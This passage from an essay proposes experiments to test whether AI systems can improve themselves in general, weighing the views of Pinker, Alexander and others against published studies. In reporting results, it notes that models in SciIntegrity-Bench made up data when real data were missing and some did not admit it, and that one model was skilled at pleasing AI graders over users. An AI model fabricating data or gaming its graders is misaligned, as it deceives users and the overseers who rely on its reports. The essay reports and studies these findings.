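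If the people who hold a view repeatedly misjudge what the next AI system will do, the view probably isn't helping them to predict, and there is less reason to consult it about later systems. This applies to Pinker's doubts about scaling and to believers who keep predicting dates. But failed predictions give no reason to think that either view contradicts itself.

### Published criteria

Researchers have proposed several signs of general or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at about $100 billion in profits (Notes from the Circus). A company could meet either standard by building a separate product for each job, so neither would show that improvement at one job had carried over to others.

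Chen and colleagues advise readers to ignore benchmark scores and watch whether systems become reliable judges of work that no program can mark, above all of research directions. They divide the skill of setting a direction into two parts. One is judging whether a proposed question is sound. The other is deciding which questions to consider in the first place, and noticing when a question has stopped being worth answering. A system could have an excellent scorer and still spend years on the wrong problem. They suggest four things to measure:

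- whether a system drops a line of work while its scores are still rising, and later events prove it right;
- which constraints it keeps when it redefines its own task;
- whether it treats a missing result as evidence;
- how much evidence it needs before it abandons an outdated goal.

They say that researchers could build a benchmark of deliberately outdated goals today, but that none exists.

Zhang and colleagues, who proved that no program can recognise every improvement, suspect that a system can't keep improving itself without help unless it has introspection, the ability to simulate its own operations and choose its changes accordingly. The system would have to obtain an adequate description of whatever part it is improving, including the weights if that part is the model itself, and be able to modify it. The researchers judge that present language models have only "quasi-introspection",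 meaning that they can monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no good evidence that they have full access to their own workings. They call introspection a candidate for a necessary condition and offer no scale for measuring it.

The threshold seems more relevant to a single program than to a company's line of models. A model that helps train its successor can read the training code and test the new weights without looking inside itself, just as people invented writing and schools without a description of the human brain. Like most of Chen and colleagues' criteria, the threshold is about whether improvement can continue, so a system could cross it and remain narrow, and finding out how broad the improvement is requires an experiment.

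### Practise one skill, then test the others

Researchers can test self-improvement by adapting the two-copy experiment on transfer, in which one copy of a model practises mathematics and both copies then take unrelated tests. In the adapted version, the practising copy directs its own practice for a fixed period, and researchers then freeze both copies. People outside the project should choose the unrelated tests only after the freeze, so that nobody can train for them. Researchers should also measure how much practice each copy needs to learn something new.

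Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, which takes the objector's side, separates problems with clear answers, such as finding a cube root, from vague ones, such as how to live a good life, and argues that they require unrelated abilities. According to the essay, believers in superintelligence treat abilities like resources in the board game Settlers of Catan, where a player with enough of one can trade it for any other. If the essay is right, practice in mathematics might help with physics exercises but should do nothing for negotiation. Someone who agrees with Alexander should expect that practice to raise scores in most other areas.

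Nobody has published the full test on a large model with a known list of training tasks. The closest published result from a system that modifies itself is the hyperagents' success at grading mathematics, which covers one new task. GPT-6.2 Astra is strong on hard problems and weak at understanding its users, as an objector would predict, but this is only anecdotal evidence because OpenAI made many changes to the model at once.

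### Take away one human contribution at a time

People usually supply a self-improving system with its goal, scorer, data and choice of problem. Researchers could run the same loop once with all four in place, then repeat it with the system supplying one of them for itself. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes work that comes close to some of these runs:

| What the system has to supply | Closest published work | Result |
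|---|---|---|
| Data | Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a model sets its own practice problems | Self-play of this kind works very well where a program can check the answers |
| Scorer | The Mirror Loop study, in which models criticised their own output for ten rounds | Each round changed less, by 55% in the end, but one outside check in round three restored progress |
| Choice of problem | SoundnessBench, in which twelve models judged 1,099 research proposals | The models were too optimistic to be reliable judges |
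| Goal | None | Not tested |

In a more ambitious experiment, A-Evolve-Training, an AI system ran the whole post-training of a model with 30 billion weights, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Over several weeks, the system proposed changes to the data and the method, launched the runs and selected which changes to keep, all without human intervention. Its model placed eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, the system detected that its internal measure was reaching record highs while the outside score stayed flat, and it began treating a high internal score as a bad sign. This is impressive, though people had fixed the objective and the range of changes the system could make.

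Pinker should expect the gains to stop when people stop setting the goal, since he holds that goals have to come from outside. Most people who think general self-improvement is possible could agree with him about the ultimate goal, so the test separates the two views only if people still set that goal and the system chooses everything below it. Removing one human contribution at a time could also give misleading results. A system might keep improving without human data if people score its work, and without human scoring if people supply the data, but fail without both. Testing every combination would take sixteen runs.

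Outsiders could learn something similar from the companies' ordinary work. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to receive reports on how much of the relevant loops the companies have automated.

### Hold computing power fixed

A company could limit its models to a fixed block of chips for a year of experiments and training runs. It would record how long the models took to halve the computing needed to reach a given score, then how long they took to halve it again, and so on. El Louadi, who thinks companies have made progress by using ever larger resources, should expect each halving to take much longer than the last, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion should predict that the halvings will get faster.

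A year would probably be enough to tell whether extra AI researchers fully make up for the lack of extra chips or add nothing. Suppose r is 2, so that doubling all the research done so far quadruples efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. If extra researchers fully make up for the lack of chips, the next two doublings take about 2.1 and 1.5 months, and all three take less than seven months. If extra researchers add nothing, the next two take about 4.2 and 6 months, and all three take more than thirteen.

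Nobody has published such a run. Whitfill and Wu's estimates from past spending conflict. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but that is little evidence of what would happen with no growth at all. Chen and colleagues cite some encouraging small-scale evidence from LEVI, a system in which a better method of searching for programs let cheaper models do the work of larger ones. To measure generality as well as speed, the company would also have to score each round's model on tasks it had never practised.

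### Repeat it where no program can mark the answers

For this test, the system would practise a task such as drafting contracts or proposing research. Experts would then compare its new work with its old work without knowing which was which. The experts must not be the judges the system practised against, because it may have learned to please those judges without doing better work. Zvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

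The ResearchArena study, which Chen and colleagues summarise, shows how much an evaluation depends on the reviewers. It had several coding agents carry out the whole process of writing a research paper. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers that also examined the underlying code and data, and the humans who checked the reviews, found those ratings too generous.

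The objector expects the experts to see no difference, or to prefer the old work. *Infinite midwit* claims that skill at vague problems can't be trained at all. The believer expects the experts to prefer the new work consistently, though by less than in mathematics. Existing evidence leans towards the objector, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did poor research and the models tested on SoundnessBench judged proposals badly. But both results describe AI systems at one point in time, and the test measures change. Zvi's newsletter noted in October 2026 that AI systems were good at "the type of research taste we can measure", which suggests that some of what looked like taste can be trained once people find a way to score it.

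### Repeat it where experiments are slow

Pinker's point that science has to wait for experiments is about speed, so someone who believes in general self-improvement can accept it. A test should therefore measure progress per experiment rather than per year. Researchers could give successive versions of a system the same laboratory and the same limit on experiments, in a field such as drug discovery, and count how many experiments each version needs to find a compound that works.

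If the objection is right, improvement gained elsewhere should not reduce the number of experiments needed. Otherwise, the first version might need 40 experiments, the next 20 and the one after that 10. That would be general self-improvement, but without an intelligence explosion, because at a month per experiment even the third version would take ten months.

I know of no published run of this kind over several generations.

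Chen and colleagues report that even in robotics, where a trial may take minutes, checking results is expensive, noisy and slow. They also describe SciIntegrity-Bench, a benchmark in which all seven models tested made up data when the real data were missing, and differed only in whether they admitted it. People, not the system, should therefore keep the laboratory records in the slow-science test.

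### What would refute each side

Pinker's strongest statement is that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Read only as a way of counting intelligences, it is consistent with any observation. If a system got better at a hundred unrelated tasks after practising one, he could say that a hundred intelligences had improved. Nobody could refute this, but the system would still have done what believers in general self-improvement expect.

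If the statement means that gains don't carry over between unlike tasks, it can be tested. A system would practise only mathematics, and outsiders would then choose ten unlike tasks on which to compare it with an unpractised copy. If the practice made no difference, the system would be about equally likely to score higher or lower than the copy on each task, and the chance of it scoring higher on nine or more would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. If that happened, and happened again with a system that had practised only coding, the claim would be false. Pinker wrote in September that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and he could bet on this one.

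Believers can also protect their view from evidence by saying that the next model will be the one that takes off. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but doesn't say where, so no single disappointing model could prove him wrong. Believers should change their minds if a system gets much better at its practised skill over several generations while its scores on dissimilar tasks and its speed at learning new ones stay flat. Specialist systems would also have to do better on those tasks, to show that there was room for improvement. If this happened with mathematics, coding and AI research in turn, it would refute the claim that systems like today's can improve in general by working on a few skills.

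Only an argument that exposes a contradiction in the idea could refute the claim that general self-improvement is conceptually possible. Failed experiments could not, however many there were. But one clear success would establish that it is possible in every sense, because whatever has happened is possible.
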